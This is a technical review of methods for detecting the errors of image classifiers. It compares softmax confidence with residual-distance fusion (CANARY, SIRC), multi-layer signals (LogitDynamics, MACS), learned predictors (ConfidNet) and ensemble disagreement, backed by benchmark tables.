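In that case, the 1,000 logits together contain everything in the feature vector, and only reducing them to one number loses information. Networks with more features than classes, such as ResNet-50 with 2,048 features, also lose information in the last layer. Experiments would have to show whether any of that lost information helps predict errors.

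### What remains after fusion

Shin and Kim tested this with a factorial experiment that varied three choices in how to turn the residual into an error score, to measure the effect of each choice separately. The residual is the part of a feature vector left after removing the directions that carry most of the variation in the training data. The effects below are for ViT-B/16 on ordinary validation images, with each score used alone.

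| Design choice | Options | Effect on AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | all training images, or only those of the predicted class | 5.6 points |
| Projection | principal component analysis (PCA), or networks that learn to compress the vector | 2.1 points |
| Distance measure | for example, Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance | 1.5 points |

The choice of comparison group matters most by far when a score is used alone. But once Shin and Kim combined each score with softmax confidence, the advantage of comparing an image with its predicted class fell from 5.6 points to about 0.2 on every network. Their explanation is that confidence already encodes how well an image fits the predicted class compared with the others. For example, if the network predicts "cat" for an image that lies between the cats and the dogs, the image is far from the typical cat and has low softmax confidence,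 so both measures flag the same error. Shin and Kim call this conditional redundancy.

Some shrinkage would occur anyway, because the combined score for ViT-B/16 gives the distance a weight of only 5%. But that weight was chosen to maximize AUROC, so a larger one would not have improved the result.

On the unusual photographs in ImageNet-A, comparing an image with its predicted class improved on softmax confidence for every network. Comparing it with all training images helped less, and made error prediction worse for ViT-B/16. One reason may be that some classes are more varied than others. Classes whose correctly classified images have more widely spread residuals also have higher error rates, with rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.64 across six networks. The distance may therefore help partly because it reflects how difficult the predicted class is.

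The best distance measure depends on how the residuals are distributed. For ViT-B/16 they are close to Gaussian, and fitting a separate Gaussian to each class does as well as nearest neighbours (AUROC 0.748 against 0.747). The residuals of Swin-B, another transformer, include many more extreme values, and nearest neighbours do better (0.760 against 0.740). Shin and Kim chose nearest neighbours because they were best or close to best on all six networks.

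They also claim that a feature score is redundant with confidence unless it first removes the main directions of variation, but their results don't support this. On Swin-B, removing 512 directions instead of none changed the combined score's AUROC by less than 0.001, while the combination improved on confidence alone by about 0.008. A distance in the full feature space therefore worked almost equally well. Shin and Kim explain that fusion discards the redundant part of the distance anyway. If so, removing those directions beforehand saves storage and computation but isn't what makes the score useful.

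### How CANARY works

CANARY is the method that Shin and Kim built from these results.

1. Run the training images through the network and keep those it classifies correctly. Compute their average feature vector μ and the 512 directions in which they vary most, which form the columns of a matrix V.
2. Compute each kept image's residual, r(x) = (I − VVᵀ)(h(x) − μ), and store it by class.
3. For a new image, compute the residual and measure its distance d(x) to the 100th nearest stored residual of the predicted class.
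4. Convert the distance and the softmax confidence to percentiles, using validation images that the network classified correctly. s_r is the share of these images with a larger distance than the new image, and s_m is the share whose confidence is no higher.
5. Combine the two percentiles:

S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r

A lower S means the prediction is more suspect, so −S is the error score. With w = 1, the ranking depends only on softmax confidence. To choose w, Shin and Kim split the labelled validation images in half, find the weight with the highest error AUROC on one half, and check it on the other. They repeat this with five random seeds. The logarithm is undefined at a percentile of zero, so an implementation needs to set a small minimum percentile.

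In an invented example, two images have confidence at the 30th percentile (s_m = 0.30). The first has an ordinary residual (s_r = 0.50), while the second has one more unusual than 99% of correctly classified images (s_r = 0.01). With w = 0.95, the second image's residual counts against it as much as a drop in confidence from the 30th to the 24th percentile. With w = 0.70, it counts as much as a drop to the 6th. These are the highest and lowest weights that Shin and Kim report for their ImageNet networks, so the same residual can have very different effects on different networks.

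CANARY adds little computation, about 50 microseconds for a single image on a consumer graphics card. For ViT-B/16, the stored residuals take up about 0.6 gigabytes.

### SIRC, an earlier combination

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, had already combined softmax confidence with the residual, but they wanted to reject both the classifier's errors and any images from classes absent from the training data. They expected softmax confidence to be best at finding errors, because training fits the softmax outputs to the probability of each class. So they designed SIRC (softmax information retaining combination) to rely on confidence unless the feature vector is very unusual.

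Written as an error score, with their default settings, SIRC is

s(x) = (1 − p₁)(1 + exp(t − 3))

Here t is how many standard deviations the length of the image's residual is above the training average. For an average image, t is 0 and the second factor is 1.05, so confidence determines the ranking. The factor rises to 2 at t = 3 and 8.4 at t = 5. An image with 96% confidence and t = 5 is as suspect as an average image with 68% confidence. The default settings need no labelled held-out data.

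Xia and Bouganis don't simply add the two scores because a given increase in the residual would then count equally whether the residual is low or high, so differences among ordinary images would disturb the confidence ranking. ViM, an earlier detector of unfamiliar inputs, adds the residual to the energy score. The results below come from Xia and Bouganis's longer paper, *Augmenting the Softmax with Additional Confidence Scores for Improved Selective Classification* (2024), and are averaged over five training runs of a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes.

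| Score | AUROC, errors against correct predictions | AUROC, unfamiliar images against correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.904 | 0.915 |
| Length of the residual | 0.476 | 0.584 |
| ViM | 0.806 | 0.929 |
| SIRC | 0.904 | 0.929 |

SIRC detected unfamiliar images as well as ViM did, but without ViM's large drop in detecting ordinary errors. It did not improve error detection, and Xia and Bouganis state that this was not its aim. When they replaced the residual's length with a nearest-neighbour distance, SIRC's AUROC for errors stayed at 0.904, although the distance by itself had an AUROC of 0.686. For unfamiliar images from classes very similar to the training classes, SIRC did no better than confidence alone (AUROC 0.855 versus 0.856).

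CANARY differs from SIRC mainly in that it compares the residual with the residuals of the predicted class, instead of measuring its overall length, and tunes a weight on labelled data.

### How much CANARY gains

The next table gives error AUROCs for five ImageNet networks, ordered by how well softmax confidence ranks errors on ordinary validation photographs. The last three columns are averages over the 77 shifted test sets on which Shin and Kim also tested distances alone.

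| Network | Confidence, ordinary images | Weight w | Confidence, shifted images | SIRC, shifted images | CANARY, shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8783 | 0.95 | 0.8537 | 0.8471 | 0.8545 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8757 | 0.95 | 0.8389 | 0.8407 | 0.8401 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8714 | 0.80 | 0.8531 | 0.8533 | 0.8576 |
| Swin-B | 0.8607 | 0.80 | 0.8298 | 0.8316 | 0.8377 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8482 | 0.70 | 0.8318 | 0.8317 | 0.8406 |

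CANARY's gains over confidence are small. Out of every 10,000 pairs of one wrong and one right prediction, it ranks 8 more pairs correctly than confidence does on ViT-B/16, and 88 more on EfficientNet-B4. Excess AURC falls by about 1% on ViT-B/16 (from 0.0582 to 0.0578) and 11% on EfficientNet-B4 (from 0.0875 to 0.0780).

CANARY's main advantage is that it rarely does worse than confidence alone. Across the 385 combinations of five networks and 77 test sets, it matched or beat confidence in 382 cases on excess AURC and 379 on AUROC, and it never lowered AUROC by more than 0.0002. SIRC matched or beat confidence on AUROC in only 215 cases and lowered it by up to 0.039. But the 385 cases are far from independent because 375 of them use corrupted copies of the same photographs. CANARY's weight of 0.95 also keeps its ranking close to that of confidence, which limits both the gains and the losses.

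CANARY improved most on the renditions in ImageNet-R, where it raised AUROC on EfficientNet-B4 from 0.813 to 0.841. However, the distance score fDBD alone did better than CANARY there on all five networks. The weight that works best on ordinary photographs may give feature information too little influence on renditions.

In the table, the gain grows steadily as the AUROC of confidence on ordinary images falls. Shin and Kim call this the headroom law and report that it holds across nine ImageNet networks. If so, an operator could estimate the gain in advance from labelled ordinary images. To rule out differences in architecture, they compared two versions of ViT-B/16 with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning. The version whose confidence had an AUROC of 0.8783 gained 0.08 points, and the one with 0.8651 gained 0.42. They conclude that the quality of confidence drives the gain. But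 fine-tuning also changes the feature vectors, so this comparison doesn't separate the two possible causes.

The larger gains may also come from correcting the kind of fault that Cattelan and Silva repaired using only the logits. Shin and Kim compared CANARY with 19 other methods, but not with this repair. Neither paper reports the experiment that would settle this, which is to repair the logits first and then test whether adding the residual distance still improves the ranking.

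### A case where fusion made the ranking worse

Gogulapati combined confidence with a simpler distance and got the opposite result. The ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 misclassified 708 of 10,000 test images. Gogulapati rescaled its 512 features to have the same spread, then measured the straight-line distance to the centroid of the predicted class. A logistic regression took a weighted sum of this distance, the largest probability and the entropy, and converted the sum into a probability of error. Gogulapati fitted the weights on the 1,000 labelled images set aside for this.

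| Score | Error AUROC | Errors in the safest-looking 50% | Errors in the safest-looking 70% | Errors in the safest-looking 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.9230 | 8 | 43 | 283 |
| Centroid distance | 0.8224 | 48 | 157 | 461 |
| Confidence and entropy | 0.9235 | 8 | 43 | 282 |
| Confidence, entropy and distance | 0.8814 | 34 | 111 | 286 |

Adding the distance lowered AUROC by 0.042 (95% interval 0.035 to 0.049, from resampling the test images), a drop much too large to come from the choice of test images. But there was only one training run, so the variation between runs is unknown. Most of the harm was among the predictions that looked safest. Operators who accepted half of the predictions would let through four times as many errors, while those who accepted 90% would see almost no difference. Adding the distance also reduced how many predictions Gogulapati could accept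 with a guaranteed error rate.

### Why the two results differ

The studies differ in almost every part of the design.

| | CANARY | ShiftGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Main test data | shifted versions of ImageNet | ordinary CIFAR-10 images |
| AUROC of confidence on ordinary images | 0.848 to 0.878 on the five main networks | 0.923 |
| Reference set | correctly classified training images | 931 correctly classified held-out images |
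| Distance | to the 100th neighbour in the predicted class | to the centroid of the predicted class |
| Common scale | percentiles | standard deviations |
| What the fitting optimizes | the ranking of errors | the fit of the predicted error probabilities |
| Number of fitted values | one weight | three weights and a constant |

Gogulapati suggests three explanations but tests none of them. The first is that the distance is redundant with confidence in a well-trained network. Redundancy could explain why the distance did not help, but not why the ranking got worse, because the regression could have given the distance a weight of zero and kept the AUROC at about 0.9235. The drop therefore shows that this way of fitting the weights produced a poor ranking, not that the feature vector contains no extra information about errors.

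The second explanation is more promising. Logistic regression is fitted to predict the probability of an error accurately, which does not guarantee that it ranks errors well. The three-signal model's probabilities were about as accurate as the two-signal model's (squared errors of 0.0535 and 0.0533), even though its ranking was much worse. Softmax confidence is also very unevenly distributed. It averaged 98.1% on the fitting images, so most images lie within a tiny range near 100%, and the differences within that range nearly vanish when confidence is measured in standard deviations.

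With Gogulapati's published weights, including distance can change which of two predictions is rated more likely to be wrong. Suppose one image has a confidence of 99% and a distance of 0.574, which is average, and another has a confidence of 99.99% and a distance of 0.70, which is less than one standard deviation above average. In each case, a single other class has all the remaining probability. The model without distance gives the first image a 5.8% probability of error and the second 3.5%. The model with distance gives them 4.8% and 5.3%, so the second is now rated more likely to be wrong, even though its softmax probability of error is a hundred times smaller.

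CANARY's percentiles keep such images much further apart. Suppose 15% of correctly classified images have a confidence of 99% or less and 45% have 99.99% or less. With w = 0.9, an image with 99.99% confidence would be more suspect than one with 99% only if its s_r were about 20,000 times smaller.

An experiment by Shin and Kim confirms that a feature score can help or hurt depending on how it is combined with softmax confidence. The score was the error in PCA's reconstruction of a feature vector, after rescaling all vectors to the same length. On Swin-B, confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.830. Combining the two with CANARY's weighted logarithms raised this to 0.833, but multiplying confidence by the percentile of the reconstruction error lowered it to 0.766.

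Gogulapati's third explanation is that centroid distance is too weak a signal. A better distance might well have helped, but weakness alone doesn't explain the harm. Shin and Kim tested CANARY on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, where the residual distance was nearly useless by itself, with an AUROC of about 0.55 to 0.57, compared with 0.82 for Gogulapati's distance. CANARY still raised the average AUROC on corrupted CIFAR-100 images from 0.7915 to 0.7959 and beat confidence on all 75 corrupted test sets. On a second CIFAR-100 network, a WideResNet, the gain was only 0.0011, and CANARY was slightly worse than confidence on 14 of the 75 sets.

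The small number of labelled errors is also unlikely to be the cause by itself, since the model without distance ranked predictions well using the same 76 errors. The difference between ordinary and shifted images may still be a factor. Confidence already ranked errors very well on Gogulapati's test images, so the headroom law would predict little or no gain there, but not a loss.

Swapping the combination methods would test these explanations. Gogulapati saved the scores for every image, so one could convert the centroid distances to percentiles and tune a single weight for ranking without training another network. If the AUROC returned to about 0.923, the logistic regression would have caused the drop. If it rose clearly above that, even this simple distance would contain information about errors that is missing from confidence and entropy.

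## Signals from several layers and trained error predictors

Most distance scores use only the feature vector just before the last linear layer, but a deep network also represents the image at every earlier layer. A prediction that settles late, or changes from layer to layer, may be more likely to be wrong. Some researchers turn this idea into a fixed formula, while others train a small model on known errors to learn which layers help predict mistakes.

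### Predictions that change on the way through the network

Researchers attach a simple classifier to an intermediate layer to find out what a network would predict at that point. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) classifies each image at every layer by its 30 nearest training images. An image's "prediction depth" is the point after which all these classifications match the network's final prediction. Easy images reach it after a few layers, and difficult ones reach it later.

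Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, attached six small classifiers to convolutional networks, at points about 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90% of the way through the computation. One network, a VGG-16, misclassified 41% of test images from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. At least one of the attached classifiers had the right answer for about two in five of these errors. Kaya and colleagues call this overthinking, and found it in up to half of a network's errors.

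A change of prediction is still a weak sign of error by itself. The same figures imply that only 21% of the images were classified correctly both at the first internal classifier and at the end. Since 59% were classified correctly at the end, almost two-thirds of the correct final predictions had changed from a wrong one at the first internal classifier. A useful score therefore has to measure how much the prediction changes, or how late it changes.

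Kaya and colleagues proposed a "confusion" score, which adds up the differences between the final class probabilities pₖ and those of each internal classifier i:

s(x) = Σᵢ Σₖ |pₖ − pₖ⁽ⁱ⁾|

On VGG-16, 5.5% of the errors had a lower confusion score than the average correct prediction, while 24% had a higher softmax confidence than the average correct prediction. These figures may overstate confusion's advantage, because the two averages, used as cut-offs, may accept different shares of the correct predictions. Softmax confidences cluster near 100%, so most correct predictions probably lie above their average of 93%, and a cut-off that accepts more correct predictions also tends to accept more errors. A fair comparison would fix the share of correct predictions accepted, or use AUROC.

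Disagreement between layers also doesn't mean that an earlier layer was right. *Vertical Fusion* (2026) measured the share of a vision transformer's final errors that its intermediate layers could correct. This share was lower where the layers' logits differed more on images that every layer got wrong (correlation −0.77).

### How LogitDynamics works

LogitDynamics (Beigelman and Freiman, April 2026) predicts the errors of ViT-Large, a vision transformer that processes an image in 24 successive blocks. Each block updates a vector that summarizes the image.

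1. Attach a linear head to each of the last L blocks. Train each head to predict the image's true class from that block's vector, without changing the network itself.
2. Run a new image through the network once. At each head, record the logit of the class that the network finally predicts, along with the K highest logits among its rivals. Do the same for the network's own final logits. This gives (L + 1)(K + 1) numbers, or 24 if L is 5 and K is 3.
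3. List the top class at each head and at the final classifier, and compute seven statistics of how stable the leading classes are.
4. Feed all these numbers into a linear model trained on images for which the network is known to be right or wrong.

In the last step, errors get a higher weight in training because they are rarer. On ImageNet, one error counts about as much as four correct predictions.

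One of the seven statistics is the switch rate. If c₁ to c_L are the top classes at the heads and c_(L+1) is the network's prediction, then

switch rate = (1/L) Σₗ 1[cₗ ≠ cₗ₊₁]

Another is the settling depth, the first position from which the top class stays the same until the end. Beigelman and Freiman call this commitment depth. A third is the share of positions that have the most common top class. Here are the predictions of five heads for three invented images, all of which the network finally classifies as "cat".

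| Top classes, from the first head to the final classifier | Switch rate | Settling depth | Share of the most common class |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, cat, cat, cat, cat, cat | 0/5 = 0 | 1 | 100% |
| dog, cat, dog, cat, cat, cat | 3/5 = 0.6 | 4 | 67% |
| dog, dog, dog, dog, dog, cat | 1/5 = 0.2 | 6 | 83% |

The third image looks fairly stable by its switch rate and by the share of its most common class, although that class is "dog" and the network predicts "cat". Only the settling depth shows that the prediction changed at the very end. The other statistics include how many classes lead at some point and how much the set of top K classes changes between layers.

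### What the earlier layers add to the logits

Beigelman and Freiman tested LogitDynamics on ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and Places365, a dataset of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. The figures are error AUPRC, on which a random predictor scores the classifier's error rate, so they are comparable only within a column.

| Error predictor | Trained on errors | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
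| Chance | no | 0.203 | 0.069 | 0.445 |
| Entropy | no | 0.577 | 0.397 | 0.704 |
| Logit margin | no | 0.547 | 0.420 | 0.673 |
| Mahalanobis distances from several layers | yes | 0.324 | 0.106 | 0.495 |
| Linear probe on a hidden layer | yes | 0.542 | 0.305 | 0.574 |
| Linear model on the top final logits | yes | 0.610 | 0.416 | 0.728 |
| LogitDynamics | yes | 0.646 | 0.443 | 0.723 |

The linear model on the top final logits is the fairest baseline, because it also learns from known errors but uses only the output layer. It closes about half of the gap between entropy and LogitDynamics on ImageNet, and it slightly beats LogitDynamics on Places365. On CIFAR-100, the 15% of images that Beigelman and Freiman kept for testing contain only about 100 errors, so LogitDynamics' lead there could easily be due to chance. The ImageNet test has about 1,500 errors, so LogitDynamics' lead of 0.036 there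 is the strongest evidence that earlier layers help.

Even that lead may not come entirely from the earlier layers. On ImageNet, the heads were trained on about 34,000 labelled images that the top-logits model did not use. A head trained on new images makes partly independent predictions, so it might help even if it used the same vector as the final classifier. One could test this by training a new head on the last block alone, using the same 34,000 images, and adding its logits to the baseline's inputs.

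Beigelman and Freiman also removed the seven stability statistics and kept only the logits from each layer. When they trained and tested the predictor on the same dataset, its AUPRC was on average 0.011 higher without the statistics, which gives little support to the idea that instability predicts errors on familiar data. Any gain from using several layers on ImageNet therefore seems to come mostly from the logits, which already show by how much the predicted class leads or trails at each layer.

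The linear probe did worse than entropy on all three datasets, even though entropy needs no training. The hidden layer may still contain information about errors that a linear probe can't use. The probe gives each hidden value a fixed weight, so it can find errors only if they lie towards one side of feature space. Some images are difficult because they fall between cats and dogs, and others because they fall between buses and lorries, and these two groups may be in quite different parts of that space. Sorting the logits avoids this problem. The first logit then always belongs to the predicted class and the second to its closest rival, so a linear model can learn that a small gap between them makes an error more likely, whichever two classes are involved.

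### Training on one dataset and testing on another

An error predictor is more useful if it also works on kinds of images it wasn't trained on. Beigelman and Freiman trained each predictor on one of the three datasets and tested it on all three. LogitDynamics lost the least accuracy when the dataset changed, followed by the model on the top final logits. The linear probe and ACT-ViT both lost much more than LogitDynamics. ACT-ViT is a larger model that learns from activations across many layers and was designed to detect errors by language models.

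The stability statistics were more useful when the training and test datasets differed, raising AUPRC by an average of 0.016. One reason may be that logit sizes vary between datasets, while a switch rate of 0.6 means the same thing in every dataset.

However, this test doesn't show that LogitDynamics can work on a new dataset without labels, because Beigelman and Freiman retrained the heads for each new dataset on images labelled with their true classes. Anyone with those labels could use them to find the network's errors and train a new error predictor directly. Only the last step, the rule that turns the layers' logits into an error score, transferred.

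A probe may transfer badly because it has learned to detect something that only correlates with errors in its training data. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) studies why models that answer questions about images miscount objects. Error detectors trained on the activations of the models' image encoders appeared to do well, but this was probably because they recognised complex scenes, where the models make more mistakes. Such a detector can still rank errors well on similar images, but it would be much less useful on a dataset where every scene is complex or where errors have another cause.

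### When wrong labels damage the output layer

Chen, Navrátil and colleagues had already combined classifiers from many layers in *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes* (2018). They trained a residual network on 30,000 CIFAR-10 images and kept another 10,000 for the error predictor. On those 10,000, they trained a linear classifier for each of 17 layers, then a model made of many small decision trees to predict errors from the outputs of all 17 classifiers.

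They repeated the experiment after replacing 30% of the labels with wrong ones, which lowered the network's accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 90.4% to 77.4%. The table gives error AUROC on the test images.

| Error predictor | Clean training labels | 30% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Decision trees on the final probabilities | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Decision trees on all layers | 0.91 | 0.88 |

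With clean labels, neither the training nor the extra layers helped. With wrong labels, training on the final probabilities raised AUROC by 0.06, and adding the hidden layers raised it by another 0.08. The model trained on clean labels relied mainly on the two highest scores at the last layer, while the one trained on wrong labels made little use of that layer and relied on layers 12 to 16. Chen and colleagues suggest that these layers were less affected by the wrong labels.

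Here the hidden layers clearly contain information about errors that the output has lost. The result also shows that labelled images for the extra classifiers don't guarantee a gain, because the predictor for the clean network had just as many. But a network trained on 30% random labels is unusually poor, so the result is weak evidence of how much hidden layers help a well-trained one.

### ConfidNet and the shortage of training errors

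*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) proposed predicting the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class, instead of predicting directly whether the classifier is right. Suppose a network assigns probability 0.96 to "cat" and 0.03 to "dog". Its softmax confidence is 0.96 whatever the image shows, but the true-class probability is 0.96 if the image shows a cat and 0.03 if it shows a dog.

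If the true-class probability is above 1/2, the prediction must be right, because no other class can have a higher probability. If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, the prediction must be wrong, because at least one class has a probability of 1/K or more. In between, the prediction can be right or wrong, though Corbière and colleagues found that the true-class probabilities of right and wrong predictions overlap very little in practice.

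A second network, ConfidNet, has to estimate this probability without knowing the true class. It takes the classifier's feature vector and passes it through five further layers to produce a number ĉ(x) between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the average squared difference between this number and the true-class probability:

loss = (1/N) Σᵢ (ĉ(xᵢ) − p_yᵢ(xᵢ))²

A second stage of training adjusts a copy of the classifier's earlier layers as well. The original classifier stays the same, so its predictions don't change.

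The gap between 0.96 and 0.03 exaggerates what ConfidNet can achieve. The estimate that minimizes squared loss is the average true-class probability over images that give the estimator the same input. If the softmax probabilities were accurate, this average would be Σₖ pₖ², which is one minus the DOCTOR score. This formula uses only the output layer, and even a perfect ConfidNet could improve on it only where the softmax probabilities are wrong.

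Training examples of such mistakes are scarce. ConfidNet's target, the true-class probability, differs from softmax confidence only when the classifier is wrong, because in a correct prediction the true class is the predicted class. If a network classifies every training image correctly, the target equals softmax confidence for every image, and ConfidNet has no examples from which to learn anything else.

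Corbière and colleagues tried training ConfidNet on validation images instead, using 10% of the data. The table compares error AUPRC.

| Dataset and network | Softmax confidence | ConfidNet trained on training images | ConfidNet trained on validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 0.377 | 0.573 | 0.334 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.351 | 0.439 | 0.342 |
| House numbers, small convolutional | 0.482 | 0.507 | 0.480 |
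| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.454 | 0.499 | 0.489 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 0.720 | 0.737 | 0.739 |

Training ConfidNet on validation images helped slightly on CIFAR-100, where the classifier was right on 95.6% of the training images but only 66.0% of the validation images. The validation set was a tenth of the data but contained about 1,700 errors, nearly as many as the 2,000 in the training set. On MNIST, the networks were more than 97% accurate on both sets, so the much smaller validation set had far fewer errors, and ConfidNet did worse than softmax confidence. Setting aside more images for validation would provide more errors but leave fewer images for training the classifier.

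Training an error predictor to estimate the true-class probability makes better use of scarce errors than training it on right-or-wrong labels, because the probability distinguishes errors where the classifier gave the true class 45% probability from those where it gave 1%. On CIFAR-10, ConfidNet's AUPRC was 0.499 with the true-class probability as its target and 0.480 with right-or-wrong labels.

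These gains were small in AUROC, from 0.915 to 0.921 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.857 to 0.863 on CIFAR-100, and they did not carry over reliably to later tests. ConfidNet had mixed results on the FD-Shifts benchmark. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) compared confidence scores on a wide range of medical images and found that none of the advanced methods it tested consistently beat softmax confidence.

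### Comparing layers without known errors

MACS, described in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025), works around the shortage of errors by learning what correct predictions look like. It compresses the activations at each chosen layer and groups the training images into clusters. If 80% of the training images in a cluster are cats, a new image in that cluster gets an 80% probability of "cat" at that layer. An image that lies between clusters gets a weighted average of their probabilities. The probabilities from all the chosen layers form a map of how the evidence for each class develops from layer to layer.

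For each class, the method combines the maps of training images that the network classified correctly and confidently into a typical map. A new image's confidence score is the cosine similarity between its map and the typical map for its predicted class. Suppose there are two classes and two layers, and the typical map for cats has a cat probability of 70% at the first layer and 90% at the second. An image predicted to be a cat, with probabilities of 60% and 90%, has a similarity of 0.99. One with 20% and 60% has a similarity of 0.74, so its prediction is more suspect.

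On CIFAR-100, this did not rank errors as well as softmax confidence did. The last two columns show the share of errors accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of correct predictions.

| Score | AUROC, VGG-16 | AUROC, ViT-B/16 | Errors accepted, VGG-16 | Errors accepted, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.87 | 0.90 | 65% | 57% |
| MACS | 0.83 | 0.87 | 63% | 55% |
| Mahalanobis distances from several layers | 0.61 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |

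MACS let through slightly fewer errors at this threshold, even though its overall ranking was worse. The multi-layer Mahalanobis method, which used errors on the training images to learn how to combine its distances, did very badly. The errors a network still makes on its training images after training may be too unusual to represent the errors it makes on new images.

MACS was much better than softmax confidence at detecting some attacks. Capelli and colleagues altered images slightly to make the networks confidently wrong. Against one such attack, the basic iterative method, softmax confidence was close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.51 on VGG-16 and 0.56 on ViT-B/16, while MACS reached 0.78 and 0.85. The attack changes the output more than it changes the earlier layers, so comparing layers can reveal it. Ordinary errors don't seem to produce such a clear difference between layers.

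For each class and layer, including hidden layers, *SPARDACUS SafetyCage* (Johnsen, Remonato and colleagues, 2025) finds the direction that best separates the activations behind predictions known to be right from those behind predictions known to be wrong. It then uses a new image's position along this direction to test whether to trust the prediction. The method performed about as well as two leading alternatives. Johnsen and colleagues found that the output layer was the most useful for the networks and datasets they tested, and that adding earlier layers did not necessarily improve the results.

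A single hidden layer can still be useful. In *How to build trust in AI systems with misclassification detectors*, Johnsen, De Cauwer and colleagues applied SPARDACUS to the second hidden layer of a digit classifier that was 97% accurate. SPARDACUS flagged about 26 of 1,000 test images, with a Matthews correlation of 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Catching 14 of the 30 errors with 12 false alarms would give about this result.

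### How many labels each method needs

The numbers below follow from the sizes of the datasets and the networks' error rates. They leave out images used only to choose settings.

| Method and dataset | Labelled images beyond the classifier's training data | Known errors used for fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion score | none | none |
| MACS | none | none |
| ConfidNet, CIFAR-100 | none | about 2,000, from the training data |
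| Chen and colleagues, CIFAR-10 with clean labels | 10,000 | about 960 |
| Linear model on the top logits, ImageNet | about 6,400 | about 1,300 |
| LogitDynamics, ImageNet | about 40,000 | about 1,300 |

LogitDynamics used about 130 errors on CIFAR-100 and 2,070 on Places365. For comparison, Cattelan and Silva's repair of the maximum logit needed fewer than 500 labelled images on ImageNet. Beigelman and Freiman did not use that repair as a baseline, so it is unclear how much of its lead LogitDynamics would keep against it.

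SPARDACUS models right and wrong predictions separately for each class, so it needs errors from every class. With ten digits, this is feasible if the classifier makes a few hundred errors on held-out images. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so even 1,300 errors would average only about one per class. LogitDynamics and the top-logits model avoid this problem by learning one rule for all classes, so an error on an image of a cat can help them detect an error on an image of a lorry.

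## Disagreement between models and between altered inputs

An error predictor trained on known mistakes needs someone to find those mistakes first. Comparing the classifier's answer with a second answer avoids this. The second answer can come from another network, or from the same network run on a slightly altered image, and the error score measures how far the two answers differ.

### Three scores from several models

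A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Monte Carlo dropout runs a single network repeatedly, with randomly chosen units switched off each time. Both methods produce M sets of class probabilities, p⁽¹⁾ to p⁽ᴹ⁾. The operator uses their average, p̄, as the prediction and can compute three error scores from the M sets.

| Score | Formula (higher means more suspect) |
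|---|---|
| Confidence of the averaged prediction | 1 − maxₖ p̄ₖ |
| Dissenting votes | share of the M models whose top class differs from the ensemble's prediction |
| Mutual information | H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(p⁽ᵐ⁾) |

H stands for entropy. Mutual information is zero when all the models give the same probabilities, however uncertain those probabilities are.

Suppose three models in an ensemble each give a probability that each of four photographs shows a cat rather than a dog. The ensemble predicts "cat" for all four.

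| Photograph | Probability of "cat" from each model | Averaged confidence score | Dissenting votes | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55%, 55%, 55% | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 99%, 99%, 3% | 0.33 | 1/3 | 0.55 |
| C | 55%, 55%, 45% | 0.48 | 1/3 | 0.004 |
| D | 97%, 97%, 97% | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

C is the most suspect input by averaged confidence, with A close behind, while B is by far the most suspect by mutual information. B and C tie on the vote count. A and D both score zero on votes and mutual information, although the prediction for A is nearly a coin toss and all three models are almost certain about D.

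Malinin and colleagues use mutual information to measure knowledge uncertainty, which arises when a network has had too little similar training data. The other kind, data uncertainty, remains even with plenty of data, for example when a blurred animal could be a cat or a dog. Classifiers make mistakes for both reasons, so mutual information misses some of them because it leaves out data uncertainty. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* uses this to explain why averaged confidence was better than mutual information for deciding which CIFAR-100 predictions to accept.

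Mutual information is more useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Malinin and colleagues trained 100 networks on CIFAR-100 and tested how well the ensemble could be used to distinguish CIFAR-100 test images from photographs in another dataset, LSUN. The AUROC was 0.884 with mutual information and 0.824 with the entropy of the averaged prediction. On CIFAR-10, the two AUROCs were almost equal. The researchers used averaged confidence to find errors.

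### Errors that training runs share

Disagreement can reveal an error only if another training run gives a different answer. Some mistakes depend on the random starting weights, and a second network will often avoid them. But networks tend to make the same mistake when the cause is common to all of them, such as misleading training images or a photograph that lacks the decisive detail.

Suppose two networks sort 100 images into two classes, and each gets ten wrong. The operator uses the first network's predictions and flags every image on which the second disagrees.

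| Errors the networks share | Images flagged | First network's errors caught | False alarms | Error AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 of 10 | 10 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0.50 |

Real networks seem to fall near the middle row. Jiang and Baek (2022), in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*, trained the same kind of network twice and compared the two networks' predictions on unlabelled test images. The share of images on which the networks disagreed was close to their average error rate. This held for several network designs and for the MNIST, house-number, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets. An operator can therefore estimate a classifier's error rate without labels by training a second network of the same kind and measuring how often the two disagree.

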